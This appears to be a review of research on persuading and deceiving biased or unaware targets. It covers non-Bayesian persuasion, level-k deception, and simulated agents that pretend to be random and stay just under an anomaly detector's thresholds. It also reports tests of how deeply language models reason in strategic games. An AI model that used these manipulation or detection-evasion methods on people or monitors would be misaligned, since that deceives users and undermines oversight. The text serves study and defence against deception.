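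### When a bias protects the target

The cautious judge gets more verdicts right than the Bayesian one because the prosecutor has to produce stronger evidence to overcome the caution. A Bayesian judge who saw the same evidence would reach the same verdicts, so caution is not a better way to reason. The overreacting judge would do better to hear no evidence. The prosecutor's exploitation gain against this judge is 35 points, of which 30 come from control of the information and 5 from the bias.

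Caution protects the judge only up to a point. At *r* = 2/7, the judge convicts only on proof, so the prosecutor must reveal the truth in every case and the judge is always right. Below 2/7, the judge acquits everyone, even when guilt is proven, and accuracy falls back to 70 percent.

According to De Clippel and Zhang, the worst receiver for a sender is one who never changes their mind, and the best is one who believes whatever the sender suggests. They also proved that for any two updating rules in a broad class that includes Bayes' rule, neither is better for the sender in every situation. A cautious receiver's beliefs still average out to the prior, so a sender could produce the same beliefs in a Bayesian. A sender who runs a single investigation and cares only about the receiver's action therefore never gains from the receiver's caution.

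The same protection can appear outside the courtroom. De Clippel and Zhang found that a customer biased against a product may be better off on average when a firm tries to sell it to them. In *Changing Simplistic Worldviews*, Senkov and Kerman (2024) studied the mistake of ignoring the connection between two facts. In their example, a company that cares only about profit must decide whether to build a factory. It relies on a consultant who cares only about sustainability. Profitable projects are more often sustainable than unprofitable ones, but the company treats the two qualities as unrelated.

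If the company understood the connection, the consultant could shape her advice so that the company chose correctly 60 percent of the time, no more often than without advice. Because the company misses the connection, she has to make her advice more informative about profit. The company then chooses correctly 64.3 percent of the time, and her own success rate falls from 95 to 90.7 percent. Senkov and Kerman proved that the mistake helps the receiver only if it makes the cases where both sides want the same thing seem rarer than they are; otherwise it can do harm.

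A bias can also change the form of the best evidence for the sender to provide. Against a Bayesian, a sender needs only one message per action, such as "buy" or "don't buy". De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender may need more when there are three or more possible states of the world and the receiver reacts too strongly or too weakly to evidence. Two messages might each persuade the receiver to buy, while a single message that merged them would not. A rule that allowed only plain recommendations could therefore hurt a sender facing a biased receiver, though it would not hurt one facing a Bayesian. In *Inertial Updating*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023) similarly found that the form of the best evidence depends heavily on how the receiver distorts the evidence, but not on how they distort the prior.

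### Evidence in stages

The timing of evidence can matter when the receiver is biased. A Bayesian receiver ends up with the same belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in pieces, so a sender gains nothing by spreading it out.

*Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) identifies when a sender can gain from the timing of evidence. The answer depends on whether the receiver's updating rule is divisible, meaning that the receiver reaches the same belief from two pieces of evidence whether they arrive together or one after the other. If the rule is divisible, the sender can't gain from timing in any situation, but otherwise timing matters in at least one. The theorem assumes that the receiver's belief after conclusive proof doesn't depend on their prior belief, along with some technical conditions. Grether's rule is divisible only when *b* = 1, meaning that the receiver gives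 the prior its proper weight, so overreacting or underreacting to the evidence doesn't by itself make timing matter.

The prosecutor can exploit base-rate neglect by presenting one or more reports that reveal nothing, followed by a single real investigation. Each time the judge with *b* = 0.5 updates, the prior odds move closer to 1:1, even when the report reveals nothing. The conviction rate is 75.8 percent with no empty reports, 86.6 percent with one, 93 percent with two and 96.4 percent with three. Kobayashi proves that the rate approaches 100 percent as the number of empty reports grows, but regards such extreme outcomes as unnatural in some settings.

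The result also depends on the standard of proof being 50 percent, the level toward which the judge's belief drifts. If the judge required 90 percent certainty, even unlimited empty reports would raise the conviction rate to only about 38 percent, compared with 33 percent for a Bayesian judge with the same standard.

In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2026) study receivers, such as the cautious judge, who never completely rule anything out and who would eventually accept the truth if they saw the same evidence often enough. They consider situations where the receiver has two options and the sender always prefers the one the receiver wouldn't choose without evidence. They prove that the sender gains from extra stages in all such situations if and only if, under the receiver's bias, the possible results of an investigation never all push the receiver's belief in the same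 direction. Cautious updating meets this condition.

The prosecutor gains from the cautious judge (*r* = 0.8) because this judge still thinks there is a 6 percent chance of guilt after proof of innocence. The prosecutor can order a second investigation that points to guilt for about 4 percent of these innocent defendants, which is just rare enough for the judge to believe the result. This raises the overall conviction rate from 54.5 to 56.4 percent, and all the additional people convicted had been cleared by the first investigation.

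A seller can exploit a cautious buyer by repeating evidence. Suppose a buyer will pay $100 multiplied by the chance that a painting is genuine, which starts at 50 percent. A Bayesian buyer pays $50 on average, whatever evidence the seller provides. A buyer with *r* = 0.5, who moves only halfway to the Bayesian belief, also pays $50 on average after one investigation. But the seller can first have an expert establish the truth. If the painting is a forgery, the seller stops, and the buyer still pays $25. If it is genuine, the buyer's belief rises to 75 percent, and a second proof raises it to 87.5 percent. The average price is then $56.25. With unlimited proofs it approaches $62.50, and Azrieli and Das found a more elaborate strategy that approaches $63.50.

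If the painting is a forgery, however, no sequence of evidence can raise this buyer's average belief above the starting 50 percent, so the seller's average price can't exceed $75. In Azrieli and Das's version of the court case, 25 percent of defendants are guilty and the judge has *r* = 0.5. With one investigation, the prosecutor can convict a third of defendants, and by the same reasoning no number of investigations can raise that rate above 62.5 percent. That cap is loose, since it would also apply to a Bayesian judge, whom the prosecutor can persuade only 50 percent of the time. Azrieli and Das did not find the best strategy in general, because it is hard to calculate even in simple cases. They contrast their buyer with someone who treats copies of the same report as independent evidence. A sender can lead that person to almost any belief.

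All these results assume that people apply their bias after each piece of evidence and use the resulting belief as the starting point for the next. Azrieli and Das show that extra stages do not help the sender if people instead remember all the evidence and apply the bias once at the end. The experiments they cite support neither assumption fully. In one, the order of the evidence often changed people's final beliefs, which would not happen if they applied the bias only at the end. In another, the previous belief was not enough to predict the next one for a large share of participants.

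### Learning the bias along the way

A real sender would usually have to learn how a receiver responds. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a sender who faces the same cautious receiver many times. Its running example is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. Some merchants treat a warning as strong evidence, while others discount it. The marketplace knows the prior and what the merchant wants, but not the merchant's responsiveness *r*, which lies between 0 and 1. It sees only what the merchant does after each warning.

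A sender loses far more by overestimating the receiver's responsiveness than by underestimating it, as the prosecutor's case shows. Suppose the judge's true responsiveness is 0.8. A prosecutor who guesses 0.75 provides slightly more convincing evidence than necessary and obtains a conviction rate of 52.9 percent instead of 54.5 percent. A prosecutor who guesses 0.85 provides evidence that would raise the belief of someone who updates correctly to 53.5 percent, but the judge's belief reaches only 48.8 percent, so the judge acquits everyone.

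The algorithm of Pan and colleagues, Safe Exploration, therefore approaches the true value from below. It starts at the lowest responsiveness at which persuasion is possible and tries higher values in equal steps until the receiver refuses or the values run out. It then returns to the last value that worked and squares the step size, so that a step of 1/4 becomes 1/16 and then 1/256. With the judge above, it would go as follows:

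1. The possible range is 0.286 to 1. With a step of 1/2, the algorithm tries 0.786, and the judge convicts. The next value would be above 1.
2. A step of 1/4 from 0.786 would also go above 1, so the algorithm reduces the step to 1/16 and tries 0.848. The judge acquits.
3. With a step of 1/256, it tries 0.790, 0.794 and 0.797, and the judge convicts each time. At 0.801 the judge acquits.

After six informative tests, only two of which fail, the prosecutor knows the judge's responsiveness to within 0.004. Each informative test takes about two cases on average, because the prosecutor learns nothing when the investigation clears the defendant.

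Pan and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total the sender loses compared with one who knew the bias from the start. Over *T* rounds, the regret of Safe Exploration grows no faster than log log *T*. Ordinary binary search, which halves the range each time, has a bound of log *T*. Between a thousand rounds and a billion, log *T* triples while log log *T* grows by less than 60 percent. The researchers also proved that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in the worst case. A more complex version of Safe Exploration achieves the same rate with any finite number of states and actions. These bounds describe only how the loss grows with *T*. Its size also depends on a constant multiplier, which differs between situations.

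Pan and colleagues proved that under this kind of caution, persuasion never leaves the receiver worse off on average than hearing nothing. A cautious receiver's belief moves in the right direction but not far enough. If it still moves enough to change their decision, the full evidence would justify the change at least as strongly. The proof doesn't extend to overreaction, as the judge with *r* = 1.25 shows.

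A sender who wrongly treats a cautious receiver as Bayesian may harm both sides. A prosecutor who makes this mistake with the *r* = 0.8 judge aims for a 50 percent belief in guilt and gets no convictions, while the judge's accuracy falls from 75.5 to 70 percent. But the mistake can also help the receiver, as Pan and colleagues show in an example with three options, which might represent buying nothing, placing a small order or placing a large one. The product has a 10 percent chance of being good. A small order gains the buyer 4 if the product is good and loses 1 if it is bad, so it is worthwhile if the buyer believes the product is at least 20 percent likely to be good. A large order is worthwhile only if that belief is at least 50 percent, but it earns the seller five times as much as a small one.

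| Buyer's responsiveness | Buyer's average gain if the seller assumes Bayes' rule | Buyer's average gain if the seller knows the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

In both rows, the seller who assumes Bayes' rule provides evidence that should raise the buyer's belief to 50 percent, hoping for a large order. The first buyer reaches only 18 percent and buys nothing. The second reaches 23 percent and places a small order, based on better evidence than a seller aware of the bias would have provided.

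### Commitment, guesswork and suspicion

The prosecutor's success depends on being unable to lie. A prosecutor who always wants a conviction, and who could see the results before deciding what to report, would report guilt every time. A judge who realised this would ignore the report and acquit everyone, reducing the conviction rate from 60 percent to zero, while a judge who didn't realise it would convict everyone. The model therefore suits a laboratory with published methods, or a platform whose warnings follow a fixed rule, better than a fraudster, who usually can't commit to anything and relies on the target's trust.

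*Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) studies a case between these two. The sender issues predictions, such as a 70 percent chance of some event, and the receiver takes them at face value. The sender may distort them as long as the average gap between the predictions and the true frequencies stays within a fixed budget. In the prosecutor's case, the prosecutor does best by announcing a 50 percent chance of guilt for a group in which slightly fewer than half are guilty. Each percentage point of permitted error then adds two points to the conviction rate. With a budget of 2.6 points, the prosecutor gets as many convictions from a trusting, unbiased judge as from honest reporting to the judge who overreacts by 25 percent.

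A careful sender who is unsure of the receiver's bias provides better evidence. De Clippel and Zhang's method also works for a sender who plans for the worst case. If the judge's belief might be up to five points away from the correct one, the prosecutor can guarantee a conviction rate of 54.5 percent by aiming for a correct belief in guilt of 55 percent. Facing a mixture of judges and being unable to tell them apart can also lead the prosecutor to provide better evidence. If more than about one judge in eleven has *r* = 0.8 and the rest are Bayesian, the prosecutor does best to design the investigation for the cautious judges. The Bayesian judges then benefit too, and get 75.5 percent of verdicts right instead of 70 percent.

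Underestimating the receiver's resistance is also the more dangerous error in other models. The economist Robertson considers a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than they value a just verdict. The prosecutor can gain from persuasion even if this aversion is extreme, but only if they do not underestimate it.

The sender may not know the prior either. The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) is new to the court and knows only that it convicts 40 percent of defendants. The share who are guilty could be anywhere from 20 percent, if every conviction was borderline and everyone acquitted was certainly innocent, to nearly 70 percent, if everyone convicted was certainly guilty and every acquittal was borderline.

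The models also assume that the receiver never changes strategy in response to the sender. Pan and colleagues' receiver has a fixed bias and treats each round separately. But a Bayesian judge who knew that the prosecutor was learning could pretend to be cautious. When the judge believes guilt is exactly 50 percent likely, acquitting is as likely to be right as convicting, so refusing to convict doesn't lower the judge's average accuracy. If the judge always insisted on 90 percent certainty, the algorithm would record a responsiveness of one-third and supply stronger evidence, and the judge would eventually get 96.7 percent of verdicts right. Until then, the judge would have to acquit some defendants who were probably guilty.

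## What can a player gain by reasoning more deeply about the other player?

The prosecutor in the last section could choose the evidence but could not lie about it. An enemy can lie without penalty. Such lies often work, even though the target knows the enemy can lie and so should not be fooled. Game theorists explain this with models in which some players reason more deeply about their opponents than others do.

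### Lying to an enemy

Before D-Day in 1944, the Allies placed a dummy army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would invade France at Calais, but they landed in Normandy. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) models this as a game. The Allies first send a message about where they will attack, which does not itself change the payoffs. Then the Allies choose where to attack and, at the same moment, the Germans choose where to defend. The numbers below are what the Allies win and the Germans lose. An undefended Calais is worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy because it is easier to attack.

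| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 0 | 1.4 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | 0 |

The message is useless between two perfect reasoners. If it contained useful information, the Germans would use it against the Allies, who would then do better to send an uninformative one. In equilibrium, the Allies attack Calais five times in twelve and win 0.58 on average. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) sets out two puzzles that this equilibrium leaves unexplained. Why would the Germans trust an easily faked signal from an enemy? If the Allies expected them to trust it, why not feint at Normandy and take Calais?

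Crawford's answer is that many players follow simple rules. Some senders always lie and others always tell the truth, but all of these simple senders attack Calais, because a sender who expects the message to work goes for the bigger prize. Some receivers believe every message, while others assume the opposite. The remaining players on each side are fully rational and know how common each rule is. Suppose the shares are as follows:

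| Senders | Receivers |
|---|---|
| 60% lie | 45% believe |
| 20% tell the truth | 15% assume the opposite |
| 20% are rational | 40% are rational |

A rational sender who announces Normandy and attacks Calais fools only the believers and wins 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63 on average. Announcing Calais and attacking Normandy wins 0.85 on average, because both the believers and the rational receivers defend Calais.

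The rational receivers defend Calais even though they know about this trick. When they hear "Calais", the sender is equally likely to be a truth-teller, who will attack Calais, or a rational sender, who will attack Normandy. If they defended Normandy, they would lose 1.4 half the time, or 0.7 on average, whereas by defending Calais they lose 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average. Over all messages they lose 0.20 per game, much less than the 0.58 they would lose if everyone were rational. Receivers who believe the message lose 1.04, and those who assume the opposite lose 0.28, so with this many liars, distrust does almost as well as full rationality.

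The rational sender's best plan depends on how many receivers are gullible. If three receivers believe the message for every one who assumes the opposite, the sender does best to feint at Normandy and attack Calais once believers exceed 58 percent of all receivers. Rational receivers are then never fooled. Crawford (2001), in a lecture on *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, thought so many believers less realistic, which would explain why the Allies did the reverse in 1944. This explanation is a guess, and Crawford admits that the real history was much more complex.

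A true message can deceive if more receivers assume its opposite than believe it. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lights campfires on the road where his ambush is waiting. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and is caught.

The advantage of being rational shrinks as more players become rational. When rational players are common on both sides, they have to randomise to avoid being predictable, and they earn no more than simple players. Crawford suggests that populations may drift towards this point, where simple and rational players can coexist.

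### Judging people by averages

Crawford's rational receivers know the odds and accept some losses. *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) instead studies targets who hold a false belief. These targets know how others behave on average across a group of situations, but they wrongly expect that average behaviour in every situation in the group.

An earlier version, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005), in *Towards a Theory of Deception*, uses the popular idea that a liar will not look you in the eye. Honest people slightly enjoy eye contact and always make it. Manipulators slightly dislike it, so they bother only when they have something to gain. If *h* is the share of honest people and *s* is the share of conversations in which something is at stake, a target who lumps all conversations together concludes from eye contact that

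chance of honesty = *h* / (*h* + *s*(1 − *h*)).

Suppose half of all people are honest and something is at stake in one conversation in five. The target is 83 percent sure that a person who makes eye contact is honest. But when something is at stake, everyone makes eye contact, so the true probability is 50 percent. A target who lends money to anyone at least 75 percent likely to be honest will lend to every manipulator.

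A target who understood the situation would lend less readily. In equilibrium, manipulators who want a loan would then make eye contact only a third of the time, and would gain nothing from it on balance. The trick also stops working if manipulators use it too often, because even the naive target's belief falls below 75 percent once more than a third of conversations have something at stake.

Psychologists call this habit of overlooking the situation the fundamental attribution error. Ettinger and Jehiel cite a 1977 experiment in which some people wrote hard quiz questions from their own knowledge and others tried to answer them. The answerers consistently rated themselves below the questioners, even though the questioners had picked the topics.

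The theory's predictions depend on which situations the target lumps together, and the analyst has to assume these groupings. In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) lists explaining them among the next steps for research.

### Models of other minds

A manipulator can plan more flexibly with a model of what the target believes and how those beliefs will change. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses the interactive partially observable Markov decision process. In the ordinary version, one player acts repeatedly without knowing the true state of the world and learns about it from the results. The interactive version adds the other player's goals and beliefs to that unknown state.

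The framework builds up players by reasoning depth. Alon and colleagues start counting at −1, one lower than the level-k model does.

1. A player at depth −1 reacts to events and does not model anyone.
2. A player at depth 0 assumes that the opponent is at depth −1, but does not know which type. After each move, this player updates the belief in each type by Bayes' rule.
3. A player at depth 1 assumes that the opponent is at depth 0, and so can calculate what the opponent will conclude from any move.

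Each player at depth 0 or above values a move by adding its immediate payoff to the payoff expected from playing well afterwards. For the player at depth 1, that expected payoff includes the effect of the move on the opponent's beliefs. A move that loses money now can therefore be worthwhile if it misleads the opponent into being generous later.

A player at depth 0 can't correctly interpret what a deeper opponent does. Bayes' rule only divides belief among the possibilities a player has listed, and this player's list contains nobody who plans around beliefs. The player will therefore attribute the opponent's actions to whichever listed type fits best. A player who could model an opponent at depth 1 would be at depth 2, and would have the same trouble with an opponent at depth 3. A player who can't work out the opponent's plan may still suspect that there is one.

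### Pretending to be random

Alon and colleagues simulated this in a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way; otherwise, both get nothing for that round.

The receiver is at depth 0 and considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. Of the other two, one wants to keep at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5, and both start with offers near zero and raise them after a refusal. The receiver gains by refusing low offers from these two until the sender will go no higher. Refusing doesn't influence a random sender's later offers, so the receiver should accept whatever that sender offers.

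The real sender is at depth 1, and exploits this difference by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer. Under the simulation's choice rule, for example, a sender of either self-interested type would open with an offer of 0.5 in only about one game in 235, while a random sender would do so in one game in 11. After that offer, a receiver who had thought the three types equally likely would be 91 percent sure that the sender was random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to produce any run of offers, so the receiver still believes that the sender is random and keeps accepting for all 12 rounds.

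A sender that wanted at least 0.1 per round kept, on average, 40 percent more than the receiver expected, and one that wanted at least 0.5 kept 70 percent more. A random sender would keep half the money on average, so the deeper sender seems to have kept roughly 70 to 85 percent. These percentages compare the sender's earnings with the receiver's mistaken expectation, not with what the same sender could earn from a receiver who recognised the deception, so they don't measure the gain from exploitation.

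Alon and colleagues also simulated a zero-sum game in which the deeper player can become the victim. Chance picks one of two payoff tables, which stays in force for 12 rounds. The entries are what the row player wins and the column player loses:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

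The column player doesn't know which table applies, and neither player sees any payoffs until the end. A row player at depth −1 who knows the table assumes that the column player chooses at random, and so plays Top in Table 1 and Bottom in Table 2. A column player at depth 0 works out the table from these moves and chooses the column where they lose nothing.

A row player at depth 1 bluffs by playing as if the other payoff table applied. The column player then picks the column that loses it 4 points, and the gap between their winnings averages 7 points per round, close to the maximum of 8. But a column player at depth 2 recognises the bluff, chooses Right and wins 2 points per round. The row player cannot explain this choice and attributes it to random error.

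### Noticing a manipulator without understanding the plan

Alon and colleagues propose the aleph mechanism, a defence for players who can't model an opponent that reasons more deeply than they do. After each round, the player runs two tests on every type of opponent it knows.

The first test checks whether the opponent's moves are typical of that type. If the type's moves don't depend on earlier play, the player compares how often each move occurred with how often that type would be expected to make it. If the moves do depend on earlier play, the player simulates many games against that type and compresses each sequence of moves with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so the opponent's real sequence fails the test if it shrinks unusually much or little compared with the simulated ones.

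The second test compares the player's total winnings with the totals from simulated games against that type. Unusually high winnings also fail the test, although the researchers note that a player could choose to react only to unusually low ones.

Once a type fails either test, the player rules it out for the rest of the game. When no types remain, the player stops trying to identify the opponent and acts defensively. In the ultimatum game, the receiver refuses every further offer, so both players get nothing from then on. In the zero-sum game, the player switches to the strategy with the best worst-case outcome.

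The threat of refusal matters more than actual refusals, because the simulated sender knows exactly how the tests work and can predict when it will fail them. It still pretends to be random, but it has to vary its offers and give the receiver enough to keep the total believable. When it would no longer benefit from the offers needed to pass, it stops pretending and the game ends. At one setting, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent. A sender who insisted on keeping at least half of each unit would play only when the tests were lenient.

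The receiver is not always better off when the gap between the players is smaller. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of strictness levels for the two tests. Against the sender who wanted at least 0.1, some combinations left the receiver's winnings about the same as without the defence, while others cut them by more than half.

The tests can also raise false alarms. At one illustrated setting, the winnings test accepts only the middle 40 percent of simulated totals, so it would rule out many senders who really are random. Random senders do not respond to refusals, so the receiver loses the rest of the money. With strict tests, the receiver earned almost nothing from random senders. No combination of test settings was best against every sender, so a receiver would need some idea of how common manipulators are before choosing one. Mistaken assumptions about ordinary opponents could also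 set off the alarm, which Alon and colleagues compare to paranoia. They suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of confidence.

The defence requires less sacrifice in the zero-sum game, where Alon and colleagues gave it to the row player at depth 1. The column player at depth 2 had been exploiting that player's bluff. The payoffs are hidden, so only the test of typical moves can help. Once it detects the unusual play, the row player stops bluffing and plays Top in Table 1 or Bottom in Table 2, which can never lose. The column player's best reply is the column worth 0, so neither side wins anything. The row player gives up nothing by being cautious, whereas the receiver in the ultimatum game has to give up money to punish the sender.

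All these results come from simulated players with a short list of possible opponents. A person's list would be longer and vaguer, which would make unusual behaviour harder to define.

### How deeply do language models reason?

If deeper players can exploit shallower ones, it matters how deeply language models reason compared with people. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Many standard games measure depth poorly because players at different levels can make the same move. When two players divide a set of items, for instance, a level-2 player may claim the same items as a level-0 player. Models may also remember the answers to famous games from their training data. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built or altered four games so that nearly every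 level up to 10 had its own best move.

In one condition, the model was told how deeply its opponent reasoned. In the other, it could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models. The figures for the second condition are for the most consistent opponents.

| Game | Told the opponent's level | Shown past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for money, with a bonus for slightly undercutting the other player | 49–91% | 81–91% |
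| Auction in which losers also pay their bids | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Claim a share of a fixed sum | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five players in a ring, each with a bonus for certain gaps between neighbours | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When told the level, the models were usually right or one step off, even at depths of 9 or 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exactly right least often because it tended to stop one step short, although it calculated the individual steps correctly. In the experiments that Zhang and Sarkar cite, people reach a depth of about four at most. In an earlier set of guessing games, models trained to reason managed about three steps and people fewer than two.

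A player gains most by reasoning one step further than the others, which requires knowing how deeply they reason. Simply reasoning further than they do does not guarantee a win. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which leading models guessed about 18 in the two-thirds guessing game, while people guessed about 37. The winning number among such people would be about 25, so the models reasoned too many steps ahead. People also adjust to their opponents. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of 15 comparisons between models and people, includes an experiment in which people chose significantly lower numbers when they knew they were playing against language models.

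Teo's own experiments tested the older Qwen 2.5 models, in six sizes, in a ten-round game in which players contribute to a shared fund. Everyone benefits from the fund, but each player earns more by keeping their own money. People typically begin by giving about half, then give less as they see others holding back. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, even in the last round, when contributing could no longer encourage future cooperation. Teo concludes that the models choose a level of reasoning at the start and do not revise it. This may not apply to other models, since Teo also cites a test of 25 models that did stop cooperating in the final round.

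Zheng and colleagues found a similar weakness in rock-paper-scissors. People beat one of the two simple programs described earlier by about six wins on average, but that program beat six language models by the same margin. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, finished 20 wins behind it. The models did better than people against the other program. Newer models have since replaced all six.

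The sender in the ultimatum game had advantages that a language model dealing with a person would lack. It knew which types the receiver considered, how the receiver updated its beliefs and how often it made mistakes. Zhang and Sarkar's models had much less to work out from past moves, yet they usually failed in two of the four games. They also chose a single move against an opponent whose behaviour was already fixed, so these tests can't show whether a model would give up money early to mislead someone later.

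A manipulator does not always need to reason deeply. In a trust game, a trained program exploited people by learning to predict their choices, without reasoning about what they expected it to do.

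## What can a player gain when the other does not know which game is being played?

The targets in the earlier models misjudged evidence or other people, but they knew which game they were playing. The judge knew that the prosecutor chose the tests, and the Germans knew that the Allies could land at Calais or in Normandy. Real targets often lack this knowledge. A customer may not know that a firm has to answer complaints, and an intruder may not know that some machines on a network are fakes.

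### Unsure, mistaken or unaware

A player can be unsure of a fact about the game, be certain of something false, or never have thought of a possibility. *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense* (2020) distinguishes the first two using honeypots, decoy machines that defenders place on a network to attract intruders. An intruder who doesn't know which machines are honeypots is unsure, while one who takes a honeypot for a valuable server is mistaken about the game. An intruder who has never thought of honeypots is unaware, which Schipper's *Unawareness* (2014) describes as lacking a concept and not just a piece of information.

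A small game in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) shows how these conditions affect play. Suppose the players are a customer and a repair shop.

| | Customer gets | Shop gets |
|---|---|---|
| Customer leaves | 1 | 1 |
| Customer orders, shop fits a new part | 2 | 3 |
| Customer orders, shop fits a used part | 0 | 2 |

The shop earns more by fitting a new part, so a customer who knows the whole game orders and gets 2. If the customer instead thinks there is a probability *p* that the shop has never thought of fitting new parts, ordering is worth 2(1 − *p*) on average, and the customer orders only if *p* is below one half. A customer who wrongly feels certain that used parts earn the shop more expects to get 0 from ordering and leaves, as does a customer who is unaware that new parts exist.

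The mistaken customer and the unaware one behave the same way, but it would take proof of what the shop earns to change the mistaken customer's mind, while the unaware one only needs to hear someone mention new parts. Neither would pay for information, because neither sees a question to ask. A customer who is unsure, with *p* at 0.6, also leaves, but would pay up to 0.4 to find out what the shop knows.

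Here the shop has good reason to mention new parts, because the customer's ignorance lowers its payoff by 2. A manipulator benefits more from a target's unawareness when the overlooked move would hurt the manipulator. Halpern and Rêgo's own example is companies that rely on customers not knowing they can complain.

People can also suspect that they have overlooked something without knowing what it is. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", a blank option whose payoffs the player can only guess. A customer would place the order after all if they thought it more than 50 percent likely that the shop would do something unforeseen that was worth 2 to them. In war, a side that suspects the enemy of having an unknown weapon may offer peace.

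### Hypergames

Peter Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 to analyse conflicts in which the players understand the situation differently. A hypergame is a set of games, one for each player, made up of the players, moves and preferences which that player believes are involved. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) illustrates this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which one player doesn't realise that scissors is allowed. It compares this example to a 1979 analysis of the fall of France in 1940, in which the French picture of the game left out a German attack through the Ardennes.

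A rock-paper-scissors player who doesn't know that scissors exists will always show paper, because paper beats rock and ties with itself. An opponent who hasn't noticed this gap mixes the three moves evenly and breaks even on average, while one who has noticed it shows scissors and wins. The opponent therefore benefits from the gap only by knowing about it. Hypergame theorists call the situation a first-level hypergame if no player realises that they see different games, and a second-level hypergame if at least one does.

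The manipulator may be wrong about what the target has overlooked. Russell Vane, who developed a version of hypergames for military planning, allowed for this with a parameter *g*, the fear of being outguessed:

value of a plan = (1 − *g*) × average payoff if the manipulator's beliefs are right + *g* × worst-case payoff

In a rock-paper-scissors example from Trencsenyi and colleagues, a player considers three possible opponents: one who can't play scissors and mixes rock and paper evenly (50 percent likely), one who plays like typical online players (25 percent), and one who mixes all three moves evenly (25 percent). The player therefore expects rock 41 percent of the time, paper 42 percent and scissors 17 percent. Always playing paper would then earn 0.25 per round on average, but it would lose 1 per round to an opponent who anticipated it. If *g* is above about 0.2, the player does better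 to mix all three moves evenly and give up the gain.

Feinberg (2021), in *Games with Unawareness*, gives an example in which one player overestimates the other's ignorance and both end up worse off. Alice has a move that she believes Bob doesn't know about. In the game she thinks Bob sees, the best equilibrium gives each of them 3. She expects Bob to play his part in that equilibrium, so she uses her extra move, hoping to get 4. But Bob knows about the move and knows that she thinks he doesn't, so he protects himself. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1. If each had known what the other knew, each would have received 2.

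The same mistake can help both players. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Feinberg supposes that each player knows about betrayal but thinks the other has never thought of it. Betraying early would reveal the option to the other, so both cooperate for nine rounds and betray in the tenth. Each earns 18 in total, whereas two players who knew everything would betray throughout and earn 0.

### What silence reveals to someone who is unaware

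Unawareness requires different mathematics from the standard model of knowledge. The standard model lists every possible state of the world, and a player knows whatever is true in all the states that the player considers possible. Schipper sets out a short proof, which Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini published in 1998, that nobody in such a model can be unaware of anything. The model therefore cannot represent a buyer who is unaware of a lawsuit against a company.

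1. The buyer must also be unaware of being unaware of the lawsuit.
2. People who are unaware of something don't know it, and don't know that they don't know it. By step 1, then, the buyer doesn't know that they don't know that they are unaware of the lawsuit.
3. Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing, because they would then have it in mind. So "the buyer doesn't know that they are unaware of the lawsuit" is true in every state.
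4. In a standard model, everyone knows whatever is true in every state. The buyer therefore does know the statement in step 3, which contradicts step 2.

Newer models avoid the contradiction by giving each player a separate, shorter list of possibilities. A modeller could instead keep the full list and have the player assign probability zero to whatever they have overlooked. Feinberg shows that this approach can describe games in which everyone moves at once, but the usual equilibrium of the resulting game rules out less behaviour than his own solution does.

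The difference matters in practice when a seller stays silent. Suppose a product is worth $10 for each star of its safety rating, and ratings from one to five stars are equally common. Only the seller knows the rating, but they can prove it to buyers. If buyers know that ratings exist, five-star sellers reveal theirs. Silence then suggests four stars or fewer, so four-star sellers reveal theirs too. This continues until only one-star sellers have nothing to gain by revealing their rating.

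*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) shows that this argument fails if the buyer doesn't know that ratings exist. Such a buyer infers nothing from the seller's silence and still values the product at the average of $30, so a one-star seller gains $20 by saying nothing. Competition may not solve the problem. Schipper describes a model in which two rival firms both know that their products may have a harmful side effect, but neither tells customers because the news would shrink the market for both.

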